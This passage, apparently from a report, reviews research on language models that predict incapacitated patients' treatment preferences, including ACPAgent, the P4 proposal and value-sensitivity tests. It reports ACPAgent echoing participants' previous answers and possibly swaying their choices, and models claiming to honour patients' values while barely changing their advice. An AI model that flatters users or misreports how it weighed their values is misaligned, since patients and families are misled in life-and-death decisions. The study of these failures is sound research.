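A developer can use a language model without writing the equation, by putting a person's earlier choices into the prompt and asking what the person would choose next. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-4 in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* They generated 50 synthetic patients from the answers that real people with a history of cancer had given in a discrete choice experiment. Each synthetic patient answered 48 questions about pairs of treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost to the patient.

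Given 28 of a patient's answers, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy when every patient had the same sample questions, and 69.9% when the researchers picked them at random. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with 5 sample questions to 64% with 10, but adding more made little difference. Accuracy was also higher when the two treatments differed more obviously.

Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues' *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* (2025), an earlier conference report of the work, compares GPT-4's 70% accuracy with a "typical" caregiver accuracy of 50%. The journal version calls the result comparable to that of surrogates, which fits better with the 68% average in the systematic review of surrogates' accuracy. Neither comparison is based on surrogates and GPT-4 answering the same questions. In the conference report, the standard deviation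 of accuracy between patients was 7.8 percentage points in one condition and 10.9 in the other. With 20 test questions per patient and 70% accuracy, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 10 points, so there is little sign that GPT-4 was systematically better at predicting some patients' preferences than others'.

It would have had little opportunity to, because the synthetic patients mostly wanted the same things. In Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues' *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), the team describes the earlier work as predicting average choices from homogeneous data, and sets out to test GPT-4 on people who differ. They generated 605 synthetic patients from a choice experiment on accepting a donor kidney, and drew each patient's weights separately from the range that the original study had estimated. The patients chose between kidneys that differed in the waiting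 time before transplant and in how long the kidney would work normally or poorly. Each patient made six choices. GPT-4 predicted one of them after seeing one, three or five of the others:

| Earlier choices shown | Correct predictions | GPT-4's average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5% | 75.6 out of 100 |
| 3 | 78.2% | about 79 |
| 5 | 80.0% | about 79 |

Increasing the number of a person's earlier choices from one to five raised accuracy by only 4.5 percentage points. One choice between two kidneys is weak evidence of how a person weighs three features, so most of the 75.5% accuracy with one choice probably came from preferences that nearly everyone shares, such as wanting a kidney that works for longer. A test with no earlier choices would have shown how much. GPT-4's average confidence was close to its average accuracy, which is encouraging, but this does not show that it was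 more confident about the patients it predicted correctly.

Synthetic patients have one advantage that the researchers could use more fully. A formula produces their choices, so anyone who knows it can calculate the best accuracy a predictor could reach. Somebody who knew Dunne's weights exactly would still be wrong 37% of the time on the doctor's first question, since the model gives him a 37% chance of choosing A. Without that ceiling, nobody can tell whether 80% accuracy is close to the best possible or well short of it. The disadvantage is that synthetic patients, unlike real ones, never misread a question, get tired after the twentieth, or refuse to weigh being washed by a stranger against other outcomes.

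The flattening gains from extra questions are a practical reason to combine a person's answers with what is known about other people. The mixed logit model, which Cheng and colleagues used to simulate kidney patients, assumes that people's weights vary around a population average. An estimate for one person can then start at the average and move towards that person's answers as they accumulate. In a simplified version, the share of the estimate that comes from the person's *n* answers is *n* / (*n* + *r*), where *r* is the variance of the random error in one answer divided by the true variance between people. If *r* is 4, one answer contributes 20% of the estimate, five contribute 56% and ten contribute 71%. A frail patient who could manage only five questions would get a prediction based about equally on his own answers and on everyone else's.

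### Examples in a prompt, or a small fitted model?

Other evidence suggests that language models are poor at inferring from examples how much weight a person gives each factor in a decision. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used answers from people who had decided which of two patients should receive a single kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. Adding 20 examples to the prompt barely helped language models predict an individual's choices. A small conventional model fitted to the same answers was right 82.44% of the time.

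The researchers also tried fine-tuning, which adjusts a language model's internal parameters through further training. They pooled the first 30 choices from each of 132 people, trained four open models on them, and tested the models on each person's last 10. The best, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58.0% to 76.7%. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no tests, scored 77.6% on the same task. Fine-tuning therefore brought the best model roughly level with a far smaller program, but not ahead of it. Because the training pooled everyone's choices, the result is better evidence about learning a group's values than about learning one person's.

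GPT-4 learned from examples in one study while other models barely did in the other, probably in part because the studies asked different questions. Most people want a kidney that lasts longer, and a model can predict that without learning anything about the individual. But people disagree about whether a young heavy drinker should get a kidney before an older abstainer, so a model has to learn how the person answering weighs age against drinking. For several of the models that Dickerson and colleagues tested, one feature also decided nearly every case. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 always favoured the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking, whereas human respondents made exceptions.

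Examples in a prompt have some effect. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) uses language models' choices to estimate how much they would pay for particular features. Showing a model a user's expensive past choices raised the amounts, and showing it cheap ones lowered them. But a prompt can move a model towards a user's priorities without making it match them. If a model starts out valuing extra months of life far more than Dunne does, a few examples might move it only halfway towards his view, and it might still recommend a tracheostomy he would refuse.

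These results favour having a language model put the questions in plain words and explain them, while a small fitted model does the arithmetic. Carol and Martin could then inspect the result, see that their father had traded two and a half months for each weekly day of help, and argue about whether he had meant it. But all of this evidence comes from models that are now old. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the larger models in the kidney study, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may learn better from examples, and researchers could repeat both tests cheaply.

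Neither method handles undecided people well. When Dickerson and colleagues allowed respondents to flip a coin between the two patients, people used the option regularly, but language models rarely did. Fine-tuned models used it more often, but more than 60% of their undecided answers came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had been undecided. A logit model does no better if the survey forces a choice, because it cannot distinguish a person torn between two options from one who does not care. That difference matters to a family. If Dunne had been torn about the ventilator, a prediction of 50% would not show that he had found the question agonising.

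### ACPAgent

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) tested a system on real people who, unlike the synthetic patients, could object to what it said about them. The researchers built ACPAgent, a prototype that uses GPT-4o to recommend for or against CPR on a person's behalf, and invited 15 people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, to train it in four workshops. Most had a degree, and 13 had already heard of advance care planning.

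Each participant picked the daily activities and goals of care that mattered most to them. They also rated, on two scales from 1 to 10, how they would balance a longer life against pain and against cost. They then worked through five scenarios about a person with cancer whose condition gets worse. In each scenario, the participant chose for or against CPR and gave a reason, then saw ACPAgent's recommendation and reasoning and said whether it matched what they would want. The researchers put the participant's preferences, latest choice and feedback into GPT-4o's prompt for the next scenario, without retraining the model or including earlier rounds.

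After reading ACPAgent's case for each recommendation, participants agreed with 65 of the 75 (86.7%). The researchers also list the choices participants made beforehand, and ACPAgent's recommendations matched only 56 of those (74.7%). In the other 19, it recommended the opposite of what the participant had chosen, and participants rejected 10 of those recommendations and accepted 9.

| Scenario | Participants who chose CPR (of 15) | Recommendations matching the first choice (of 15) |
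|---|---|---|
| 1. Treatable infection | 12 | 12 |
| 2. Incurable cancer, one to two years to live | 8 | 12 |
| 3. Bedbound after chemotherapy | 3 | 8 |
| 4. Nursing home, with money short | 6 | 12 |
| 5. Weeks to live, relatives disagree | 3 | 12 |
| Total (of 75) | 32 | 56 |

The 74.7% is the fairer measure of how well ACPAgent predicted people's choices, but it should be compared with a base rate. A rule that recommended CPR in the first two scenarios and not in the last three would have matched 53 of the 75 choices without using any information about the participants, only three fewer than ACPAgent matched after training on personal values. That rule was chosen with hindsight, but anyone might have guessed it from the prognoses.

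The list of choices also suggests that ACPAgent may have given a participant's previous choice, which was in its prompt, more weight than the new circumstances. From the second scenario onwards, its recommendation matched the participant's choice in the previous scenario in 57 of 60 cases. Participants changed their minds from one scenario to the next 17 times, and ACPAgent anticipated two of those changes. Two participants noticed something similar. One complained that the system was "very agreeable", and another that it "just followed what I want".

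A system that repeats a person's last answer will look accurate as long as the person's answers stay the same. It will fail when circumstances change, which is when a family most needs help. Dunne's last major treatment decision was to consent to heart surgery at 70. A system that repeated that answer would continue his ventilation without accounting for what life after a tracheostomy would be like.

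Judged against participants' first choices, ACPAgent recommended CPR 13 times to people who had refused it and recommended against it 6 times to people who wanted it. If wrongly withholding CPR is four times as bad as wrongly giving it, as assumed earlier, the 6 mistaken recommendations against CPR did more harm in total than the 13 mistaken recommendations for it.

Participants who disagreed said that ACPAgent had overlooked matters such as their family's emotions, the cost of care and the real prospects of recovery. One widow wanted CPR in most scenarios, even though she knew it seldom works, so that her children would know somebody had tried: "just to make everyone happy, just to know they did something". To a system that learns from choices and considers only months of life and dependence, her answers would look like those of someone who badly wants to survive. The system might then predict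 that she would accept months on a ventilator, which could make things worse for her children. A survey can measure only the reasons its designers thought to include, so it is worth asking people *why* they chose, as ACPAgent did, even if the system makes poor use of the answer.

Another participant said she would accept CPR unless someone told her what might follow, because she assumed she would return to normal. Meier and colleagues similarly found that older Swiss adults greatly overestimated how many people survive CPR. A system that questions people has an advantage over a survey because it can give them the facts before it records their answers. But some participants wanted facts that nobody has, such as how much pain they personally would feel, and a system that gave a confident figure would mislead them.

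### Reflection or influence?

The nine reversals account for the whole difference between 74.7% and 86.7%. Sim and colleagues suggest that ACPAgent's reasoning may have helped people see their own priorities more clearly. That is a reasonable hope, since few people have thought hard about CPR and a first answer in a workshop need not be final. Good doctors also encourage patients to reconsider, and advance care planning would be pointless if conversation never changed anyone's mind. One participant said that "the bot give me words that describe what I'm feeling". Another, who changed her ratings as she went along, felt that the system was training her to plan properly.

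Kenny Choo, who led the work, told Asia Research News in *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* that he would caution against treating 86.7% as a measure of success. He said the agreement could reflect acquiescence, automation bias (people's tendency to defer to a machine) or "simply an agreeable model". The researchers add that presenting ACPAgent as personalised may have increased participants' trust in it.

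The clearest case for influence is one man who had never heard of advance care planning. In the third and fifth scenarios he refused CPR, ACPAgent recommended it, and he switched to accepting it. In the fourth he chose CPR, ACPAgent recommended against it, and he switched to refusing it. Each recommendation matched his own first choice in the previous scenario. He may have found good reasons in the text each time, but it is hard to believe that all three recommendations reflected his settled values. He accounts for three of the reversals, and there were only nine in total, which is too few to generalise far from.

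A better experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could write equally persuasive reasoning for and against CPR and show each participant one at random. If people accepted whichever they saw, the text would be changing their answers rather than revealing them. If they accepted only reasoning that fitted their stated goals, reflection would be the better explanation. Asking everyone again a month later, without the system, would show which changes lasted.

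The distinction matters more for a system that will later speak for the patient than for an ordinary adviser. ACPAgent's prompt for each new scenario included whether the person had agreed with its last recommendation. A system built this way can suggest a view, record the person's agreement, and then treat that agreement as evidence of what the person values. After a few rounds, the record may contain positions that the model suggested, in the model's words. Choo warns that people may then be unable to tell which values are their own. Their relatives would find it even harder. If Carol read a fluent statement that her father valued independence above survival, she could not tell whether he had said so himself or had clicked "yes" on a paragraph the model wrote.

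The reversals can be counted only because ACPAgent asked people to choose before it showed them anything. Part of the remedy is for a system in clinical use to record that first choice, the person's own words and any later change as separate entries. It should report its accuracy against the first choices, or against later answers given without its help. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from the National University of Singapore, already cites the higher figure, 86.7% agreement, as an early result for the language-model system the university is developing.

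### Why did help do so little for surrogates?

A system might learn a patient's values well and still do little good if the surrogate does not use what it has learned. A small test of P4-DT, a personalised predictor described in an August 2026 preprint, offers a first look at this problem. Across 12 pairs of patients and surrogates, P4-DT matched the patients' choices 81.7% of the time. Surrogates matched them 55.0% of the time on their own and 61.7% with P4-DT's help.

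The study had only 12 pairs. Its percentages are consistent with five predictions per pair, or 60 in all, of which the agent got 49 right, the unaided surrogates 33 and the assisted surrogates 37. If so, the assistance added four correct predictions, which could easily be chance. The agent's lead of 12 over the assisted surrogates is harder to attribute to chance, although there were few pairs and answers from the same pair tend to resemble each other.

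If surrogates had always copied the agent, they would have gained 16 correct predictions instead of four. Assuming they switched to the agent's answer at the same rate whether it was right or wrong, they did so in about a quarter of disagreements.

One likely reason is that surrogates are confident in their own judgement. Carol has known her father all her life and remembers what he said after visiting his brother. If a program's prediction differed from hers, she might well conclude that it left something out. She would sometimes be right, but she could not tell when. A surrogate who knew that the agent's predictions had been right in about 80% of similar cases, and relatives' in about 55%, would have a reason to defer to it more often. But she would need to see that record before she saw the prediction, and no system yet has a long enough record.

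Like the respondents in the experiment that Psychiatric News summarised, surrogates may also have leaned towards what they would want for themselves. Better information about the patient does not remove that tendency or change what the surrogate can bear to do. Martin might accept that his father would probably refuse the tracheostomy and still be unable to say "stop". A study that recorded only his final answer would count this as a failure of prediction.

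Whether surrogates receive a recommendation or the patient's own answers could also matter. An agent that has questioned the patient has evidence the surrogate has never seen, and a recommendation alone does not pass it on. Carol might dismiss "he would refuse" but be persuaded by her father's answers, particularly if he had chosen 12 months of independence over 24 months of dependence and explained why. Researchers could test this by giving some surrogates only the agent's prediction, others only the patient's answers, and a third group both. If the answers alone helped as much as the prediction, the main benefit would come from questioning the patient, and a family could get much of it from a written record.

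Surrogates' resistance has some value. A relative who copied ACPAgent would have copied its tendency to repeat the last answer, and only somebody who knew the patient might notice that the circumstances had changed. But resistance also limits what a hospital can expect from the system. If the system only advises, the accuracy that matters for the patient is the assisted surrogate's, which was 61.7% in this small test.

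## Can a system learn those values from the records and messages a patient leaves?

Asking people about their wishes in advance helps only those who were asked, and nobody asked Walter Dunne. The personalised patient preference predictor (P4) would instead infer his choices from his records and messages.

### The P4 proposal

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed further training a general language model on text by or about one patient. The main sources would be the patient's emails, blog posts, social media posts and the treatment decisions in their health records. Doctors could also record and transcribe consultations if the patient agreed, and developers might add browsing and shopping histories. Other versions of the proposal use the patient's answers to hypothetical questions, add what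 relatives and friends report, or start from a model already trained on a whole population's survey or health data.

The choice of sources would matter a great deal for Dunne. The best evidence of how he felt about dependence is what he said aloud to Carol after visiting his brother, and a P4 built only from his digital records would miss it. To include it, somebody would have to ask Carol, and Martin might dispute her memory.

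Doctors would ask the finished model which treatment the patient would want, how the patient would want others to make the decision, and how certain and how strong those preferences are. Earp and colleagues do not specify how to word these questions. A simple method would be to describe Dunne's condition, ask whether he would accept the tracheostomy, and compare the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" as the next word. If "no" gets 0.56 and "yes" gets 0.24, the implied chance of refusal is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.24), or 70%. But that number describes which word is likely to come next, so researchers would have to check its calibration before a family could read it as the chance that he would refuse.

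### How fine-tuning works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's internal weights to make real text more probable, by reducing this quantity:

loss = −Σ log P(token | all the tokens before it)

The developer of the general model has already done this with an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning continues the process with a small collection, in this case Dunne's. Afterwards the model is more likely to produce his turns of phrase and opinions he often expressed. Earp and colleagues describe changing only the last few layers of the network, so that the model keeps its general command of language.

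This procedure gives a sentence about illness no more weight than one about the weather. Earp and colleagues therefore suggest training for more epochs, or complete passes, on the medically relevant documents. Suppose Dunne left 400,000 words of email and 4,000 words of notes about his treatment decisions. The notes make up about 1% of the training text if the model trains on everything once, and about 9% if it trains on the notes ten times. Further repetition would raise the share, but it would also make the model more likely to memorise the notes rather than learn anything general from them.

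The early demonstrations that Earp and colleagues cite mostly concerned style and argument. A model fine-tuned on the publications of three of the proposal's authors seemed to pick up their style and reasoning, and another, fine-tuned on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work, answered new questions in ways convincingly similar to his. However, Dennett had written about related questions throughout his career, while Dunne wrote nothing about ventilators.

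The alternative to fine-tuning is retrieval, in which a system searches the records for relevant passages and either shows them to the family or puts them in a language model's prompt. Retrieval keeps each of Dunne's emails intact, with its date and recipient, whereas nobody can find the individual emails in a fine-tuned model's weights.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a model fine-tuned on a patient's own messages and records. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues wrote in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (April 2026) that they were working on a detailed prototype but had not completed or formally tested it. They describe the Swiss proof of concept as "P4-like", but that model learned from survey answers and used nothing the participants had written. The case for the P4 therefore rests largely on research outside medicine,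 particularly one study.

### What does "about 85%" measure?

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 Americans about their lives, work, health and politics for about two hours each. The researchers put each transcript into a language model's prompt and instructed the model to imitate the person interviewed. The people and their simulations then answered the same 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. Two weeks later, the people answered the questions again.

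The simulations matched people's first answers 68.85% of the time. The people themselves matched their first answers 81.25% of the time. The famous figure is the ratio of the two:

normalised accuracy = 68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

In their 2026 reply to critics, Earp and colleagues suggest that "something like 85% accuracy" on treatment choices would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85% is a normalised score, whereas the surrogates' average of 68% is the plain share of correct predictions. If patients repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time, surrogates would score about 84% on the normalised scale. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, rejects the study as evidence for the P4, but she too treats the 85% as the share of correct answers. Comparing the plain shares wouldn't settle which is better either, because the survey questions had 3.7 possible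 answers on average. Guessing would have scored only 27% on them, whereas a surrogate guessing yes or no has a 50% chance of being right.

A predictor can also get a normalised score above 1, where 1 means matching people's own consistency. Suppose a person gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time. If asked twice, they will give the same answer both times 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a predictor that always named their usual answer would be right 90% of the time.

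Simulations that used only age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71%, so the interviews accounted for 14 of the 85 percentage points. Removing four-fifths of the transcript at random reduced the score to 79%, but replacing the full transcript with a bullet-point summary reduced it only to 83%. What people said evidently mattered much more than how they said it. This is a problem for the P4, because fine-tuning copies a person's style more dependably than anything else about them.

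### Would the result carry over to treatment choices?

In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues repeated the work with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and removed 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated questions in the interview. Accuracy on the remaining 150 was 69.4%. They also used the model to check whether each person's survey answers could be found in the interview transcript. It found 10.5% of answers stated outright and 41.4% either stated or implied. The stated-or-implied share was 70% for questions about facts and behaviour but only 24% for questions about social and moral attitudes. Whether to live on a ventilator is closer to a question about attitudes, and most people's emails probably reveal less about it than a two-hour interview would.

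The participants also played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. None of the prompt-based simulations predicted their choices more closely than predicting the average choice for everyone. The researchers suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when something is at stake. Dunne's family needs to know how he would act on his values to decide about his ventilator.

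Other tests have had weaker results. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that models given rich personal information were only modestly more accurate than the same models without it, and that their answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with the real people's. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026), which is closer to medicine, personalised models predicted how people would rate quit-smoking messages on a five-category scale. The best models chose the right category 45% to 49% of the time, substantially outperforming the other methods.

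Park's study shows that a model can infer answers a person never gave. On questions that the transcripts neither stated nor clearly implied, the interview simulations were still five percentage points more accurate than those using only demographic facts. But we can't tell from a score of 85% on a social survey how accurately a model would predict someone's wishes about a tracheostomy, and Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a policy brief by the study's own researchers, cautions that these systems are not yet reliable. Earp and colleagues propose a longer interview focused on medical preferences, which might well do better. But the P4 would then have to question people in advance, which would again have been too late for Dunne.

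### Does the answer depend on the wording?

*Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (Starke and Jox, 2024) points out that doctors would not rely on a relative who favoured or opposed life support depending on how the question was worded. Language models have sometimes been inconsistent in this way. Earp and colleagues accept the problem but reply that developers can test wordings systematically, train the staff who ask the questions and combine the answers to several versions of a question. They add that people are susceptible to framing too.

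Averaging the model's answers across several wordings of a question would reduce the effect of any one wording. Suppose a hospital asks about Dunne's tracheostomy in 20 ways, and the model predicts refusal in 14 of them. If all 20 versions mention a hole in his neck and none mentions his chance of getting home, the average will still be slanted. And 70% is the share of wordings for which the model predicted refusal, which may not be the chance that Dunne would refuse.

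To find out, Earp and colleagues would run the usual test on people who still have capacity. They would also study people close to losing it, using only older records to predict the preferences those people state shortly before they lose capacity and, where possible, after they recover. This is a good design for a P4 because it would test whether existing records are enough.

But the researchers would first have to decide what counts as a correct prediction. Earp and colleagues want the P4 to identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if a morbid fear of needles would have made the patient refuse it. That prediction would count as wrong in a test against stated choices. The researchers would also have to specify, in the question they give the model, whether it should predict the refusal or disregard it.

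### Falling back on common views

Starke and Jox also worry that a fine-tuned model could revert to the views most common in its original training data while still using the patient's characteristic phrases. Carol and Martin might then believe an answer sounded like their father when it reflected almost none of his views. Earp and colleagues reply that this risk depends on technical choices, such as how many layers the developer updates and for how many epochs, and that only experiments can show how well a P4 would avoid the problem.

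The 2026 revision by Park and colleagues offers a partial test. When the model had only demographic facts about a person, its answers matched those it gave with no personal information 75% of the time, and matched the person's own answers 61% of the time. When its prompt included the person's interview and survey answers, agreement with its default answers fell to 64% and agreement with the person rose to 73%. Rich personal data can therefore move a model away from its default views. But these participants had talked for two hours and answered a long survey, and nobody has shown that eight years of ordinary email would have the same effect.

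Personal data may not help every group equally. Ahmad expects models of individual patients to represent minority values much better than models trained on whole populations. The original version of Park's study reported that interviews reduced differences in accuracy across racial and ideological groups. But in the revision, the accuracy gap between racial groups was 1.8 percentage points wider with interviews than with demographic facts alone, though combining interviews with surveys narrowed the gap between political groups.

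A decent overall score can hide the problem that Starke and Jox describe. Suppose the general model agrees with a patient on 65 questions out of 100. A P4 that gets 60 of those right, and 10 of the other 35, is 70% accurate overall but only 29% accurate where the patient's view differs from the default. Those are the cases that justify building a personal model, so developers should report accuracy on them separately. For an individual patient, they could also compare the model's answers to the same question before and after fine-tuning. If it gives a 70% chance of refusal both before and after training on Dunne's emails, the emails have probably contributed little.

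### Messages written for an audience

Several critics object that people use social media to present their lives as they want others to see them. Earp and colleagues cite evidence that some people express themselves more freely online, and that those who feel able to do so tend to post more often and reveal more about themselves. Perhaps a system could use these patterns to judge whose posts to trust. Earp and colleagues add that advance care planning has a similar weakness, because patients may stress family or religion to please whoever is listening.

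The second reply is better. Someone can post frankly about a divorce without revealing anything about their views on ventilation. The evidence is about how freely people feel they express themselves, and it doesn't show that what they express predicts their medical choices. Advance care planning can distort what people say, but the patient is at least answering the relevant question, and the doctor can ask follow-up questions.

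People write private messages with a reader in mind too, and Dunne may have written cheerfully to Martin about the future to avoid worrying him. How often he mentioned something is also a poor guide to how much it mattered to him. A man might send 50 messages about a graduation and mention his fear of a nursing home only once. Earp and colleagues would let people exclude sources they consider misleading, but this helps only those who do so while they still have capacity.

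### Can the model explain its answer?

A P4 could give reasons for its prediction. Earp and colleagues imagine one citing a 1990 email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as a friend's father had been after a stroke. The family could then judge how much weight to give the email.

But language models sometimes invent sources, so the email might not exist, though someone could check that by searching for it. It is harder to tell whether a real email affected the prediction or the model cited it only because it made a plausible reason. Marchegiani explains that tracing a fine-tuned model's output back to particular training examples takes a great deal of computing, and that methods which look for matching text do poorly when the model paraphrases. If the email were in the prompt, a researcher could remove it and see whether the answer changed,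 but testing a fine-tuned model this way would mean repeating the training without the email.

### Unnecessary or unhelpful?

In the 1990 example, the email would be useful even if the family ignored the prediction. Marchegiani bases her case against the P4 on this point. She argues that a P4 must predict accurately and base its prediction on values the patient expressed, since otherwise it is only a disguised version of the population-based predictor. It can do both only if the records contain relevant evidence, in which case the family should read that evidence and does not need the P4. Without such evidence, the P4 fills the gap with patterns from other people's text, which is unhelpful and may mislead.

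Her example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. If Alice had written to a close friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse than such a life, her family would learn more from reading that conversation than from a prediction. They could see when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking. Fine-tuning discards this context. If she had never written anything relevant, the P4 would still produce an answer that looked just as personal.

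In the most realistic case, the evidence is mixed. Suppose Alice spent years repeating her church's view that withdrawing life support is a sin, then confided her doubts to one friend while still telling her family what they expected to hear. A model fine-tuned on her messages would probably follow the view she expressed more often. Training for extra epochs on her private conversations would not help, because both views appear in them. If somebody already knows which messages matter, they can read those messages instead of training a model on them.

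Marchegiani's alternative is the Patient Preference Retriever, which would work roughly as follows:

1. The system splits the patient's records into short passages and keeps the date and source of each.
2. It converts every passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors.
3. A doctor enters the medical question, and a language model rewrites it as two statements, one accepting the treatment and one refusing it.
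4. The system finds the passages whose vectors are closest to each statement.
5. It shows them word for word, as evidence for or against treatment, with links to the originals.

A common measure of how close two vectors are is the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (|a||b|). It is better at detecting a shared subject than a shared opinion. "I want to be kept alive" and "I don't want to be kept alive" often have similar vectors, so searching for either could return much the same passages, and another method would have to sort them by opinion.

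Sorting what a patient has left behind into evidence for and against life support requires the kind of inference that Marchegiani hoped to avoid. Her sample output lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as evidence against life support, and a remark that faith is a big part of who she is as evidence for it. Both labels rely on assumptions about what donors and religious people usually want. The retriever's advantage is that Alice's family can see the quotation and reject the label.

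The best reply to the dilemma is that evidence can be relevant without being decisive. Suppose Dunne's messages contain eight remarks about accepting help, each 1.3 times as likely to come from a man who would refuse the tracheostomy as from one who would accept it. No single remark would persuade anybody. But if the odds start even and the remarks are independent, together they raise the odds of refusal to 1.3⁸, or about 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. A model might combine such clues better than two exhausted children reading a list. But if all eight remarks express one passing mood, they count as little more than one remark, and the probability is only about 57%. A P4 that could not tell these cases apart would be badly overconfident.

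The 1.3 comes from other people's behaviour, as Marchegiani could answer, but any interpretation of a quotation also draws on other people's behaviour. When Carol takes "I never want to end up like that" to cover a tracheostomy, she is relying partly on what people generally mean by such words. The accuracy of this kind of prediction doesn't settle whether it respects the patient's autonomy.

Marchegiani concedes in a note that accuracy is an empirical matter. She would require a P4 to outperform both the retriever and human surrogates, probably by a significant margin, to make up for its lack of transparency. That is a fair test, but it should include a third system, in which a language model reads the retrieved passages, estimates a probability and quotes its evidence. This system could combine weak clues while keeping the sources visible.

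It might also make fine-tuning on one person unnecessary. Marchegiani doubts that years of records would fit in a prompt, but models that accept about a million tokens have been available since 2024, and 400,000 words of email would fit. She also thinks fine-tuning would almost certainly be less accurate than prompting. The revision by Park and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that. The open model Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuned on participants' answers, predicted personality about as well as Claude did with the same personal information in its prompt (correlations of 0.84 and 0.86). But Qwen had learned from many people's data how interviews and surveys relate to personality. A medical equivalent would be trained on many patients' records and treatment choices, and then be given Dunne's records.

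### Who may read the messages?

Any of these systems would need permission to use Dunne's private correspondence. Earp and colleagues would ideally have people consent while they have capacity, choose which sources to include, and say how much weight the prediction should have against their relatives' views. Marchegiani notes that this approach faces many of the same practical obstacles as advance directives. Still, agreeing to let a system read one's email takes less effort than deciding how one wants to die, so more people might do it. Because agreeing is easy, it is important to check that they understand what they are agreeing to.

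Earp and colleagues list four options for patients who never consented: ask a surrogate, use only public information, proceed without consent, or do not proceed. They don't choose among these, but they say hospitals should at first follow existing law and ethical standards. A surrogate's consent is a weak protection. Dunne might trust Carol to decide about his ventilator and still not want her to read his messages. Surrogates who disagree could also influence the prediction by choosing what to hand over, since Carol and Martin have records of different conversations with him. Somebody independent should decide which sources to use before anyone sees a result.

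The messages also contain other people's private information. Dunne's phone may hold his brother's complaints about the nursing home or a friend's account of her cancer, and neither agreed to let a hospital use their messages. Marchegiani admits that her retriever makes this problem worse, because it quotes conversations directly and could reveal an affair or somebody's sexual orientation to the family. She suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could review the passages first. A P4 would seem to expose less, but fine-tuned models can reproduce parts of their training text, so a hospital would have to protect the model as carefully as the messages.

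Earp and colleagues point out that a hospital could run an open model on its own computers and send nothing to an outside company. Qwen's results suggest that it could do this without losing much accuracy. But a local model protects Dunne's privacy only from outsiders, and the people he most wanted to keep some things from may be at his bedside. The hospital would therefore still need the reviewer. It should also show the family only passages that bear on the decision, and delete the model and its search index once the decision is made.

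## Does a language model act on the patient's values or on someone else's?

Suppose a system has correctly learned from Walter Dunne's records that he would rather have a shorter life than depend on daily help. A language model that turns this into advice about his tracheostomy can still fail to act on that preference in three ways. It can mention the preference but recommend what it would have recommended for anyone. It can weigh the options using default values from its training. Or it can defer to whichever of his children is using it.

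Researchers can tell these failures apart by changing one thing at a time. If they reverse the patient's stated values and the advice stays the same, the values had no effect on it. If they leave out the patient's values, the advice shows the model's defaults. If they change only what the relative asks for, any change in the advice is a concession to the relative.

### How well does the advice fit the patient?

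Nolan, Balch and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating Patient Values in Large Language Model Recommendations*, tested language models on decisions much like Dunne's. They wrote scenarios about 50 simulated patients who had lost capacity and needed an urgent decision about a particular treatment. For each patient they invented five sets of values, recorded in three formats: numerical questionnaires, written questionnaires and short free-text narratives. The models had to identify the treatment under consideration and then make a recommendation that took account of the patient's values. They identified the treatment correctly in 44 of the 50 scenarios.

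Three experts independently rated the results. Nolan and colleagues report average scores of 3.92 out of 5 for being medically reasonable and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's documented values. Scores were highest when the values came as a short narrative, which most families could write more easily than they could fill in a numerical questionnaire.

An average of 3.58 on a scale from 1 to 5 could mean that nearly all the advice fitted the patient fairly well, or that about 65% fitted perfectly and 35% not at all, which would be much more dangerous. The average also doesn't show how much the advice changed between the five sets of values. A model that recommended surgery every time would still score well for the versions of the patient who wanted surgery.

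### Mentioning a value without acting on it

In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) measured that change using two cases based on the records of patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Four models received each case in 13 versions. One stated no preference, and each of the others added a sentence or so from the patient, such as a wish for the safest option or a willingness to take risks. These statements covered both sides of six subjects, including cost, risk, and length versus quality of life. Each model scored its own recommendation from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive).

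The models reported that they had acknowledged the patient's values every time. Their scores moved much less:

| Model | Score with no stated preference | Average shift when the patient stated one | Shifts in the expected direction (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 8 |

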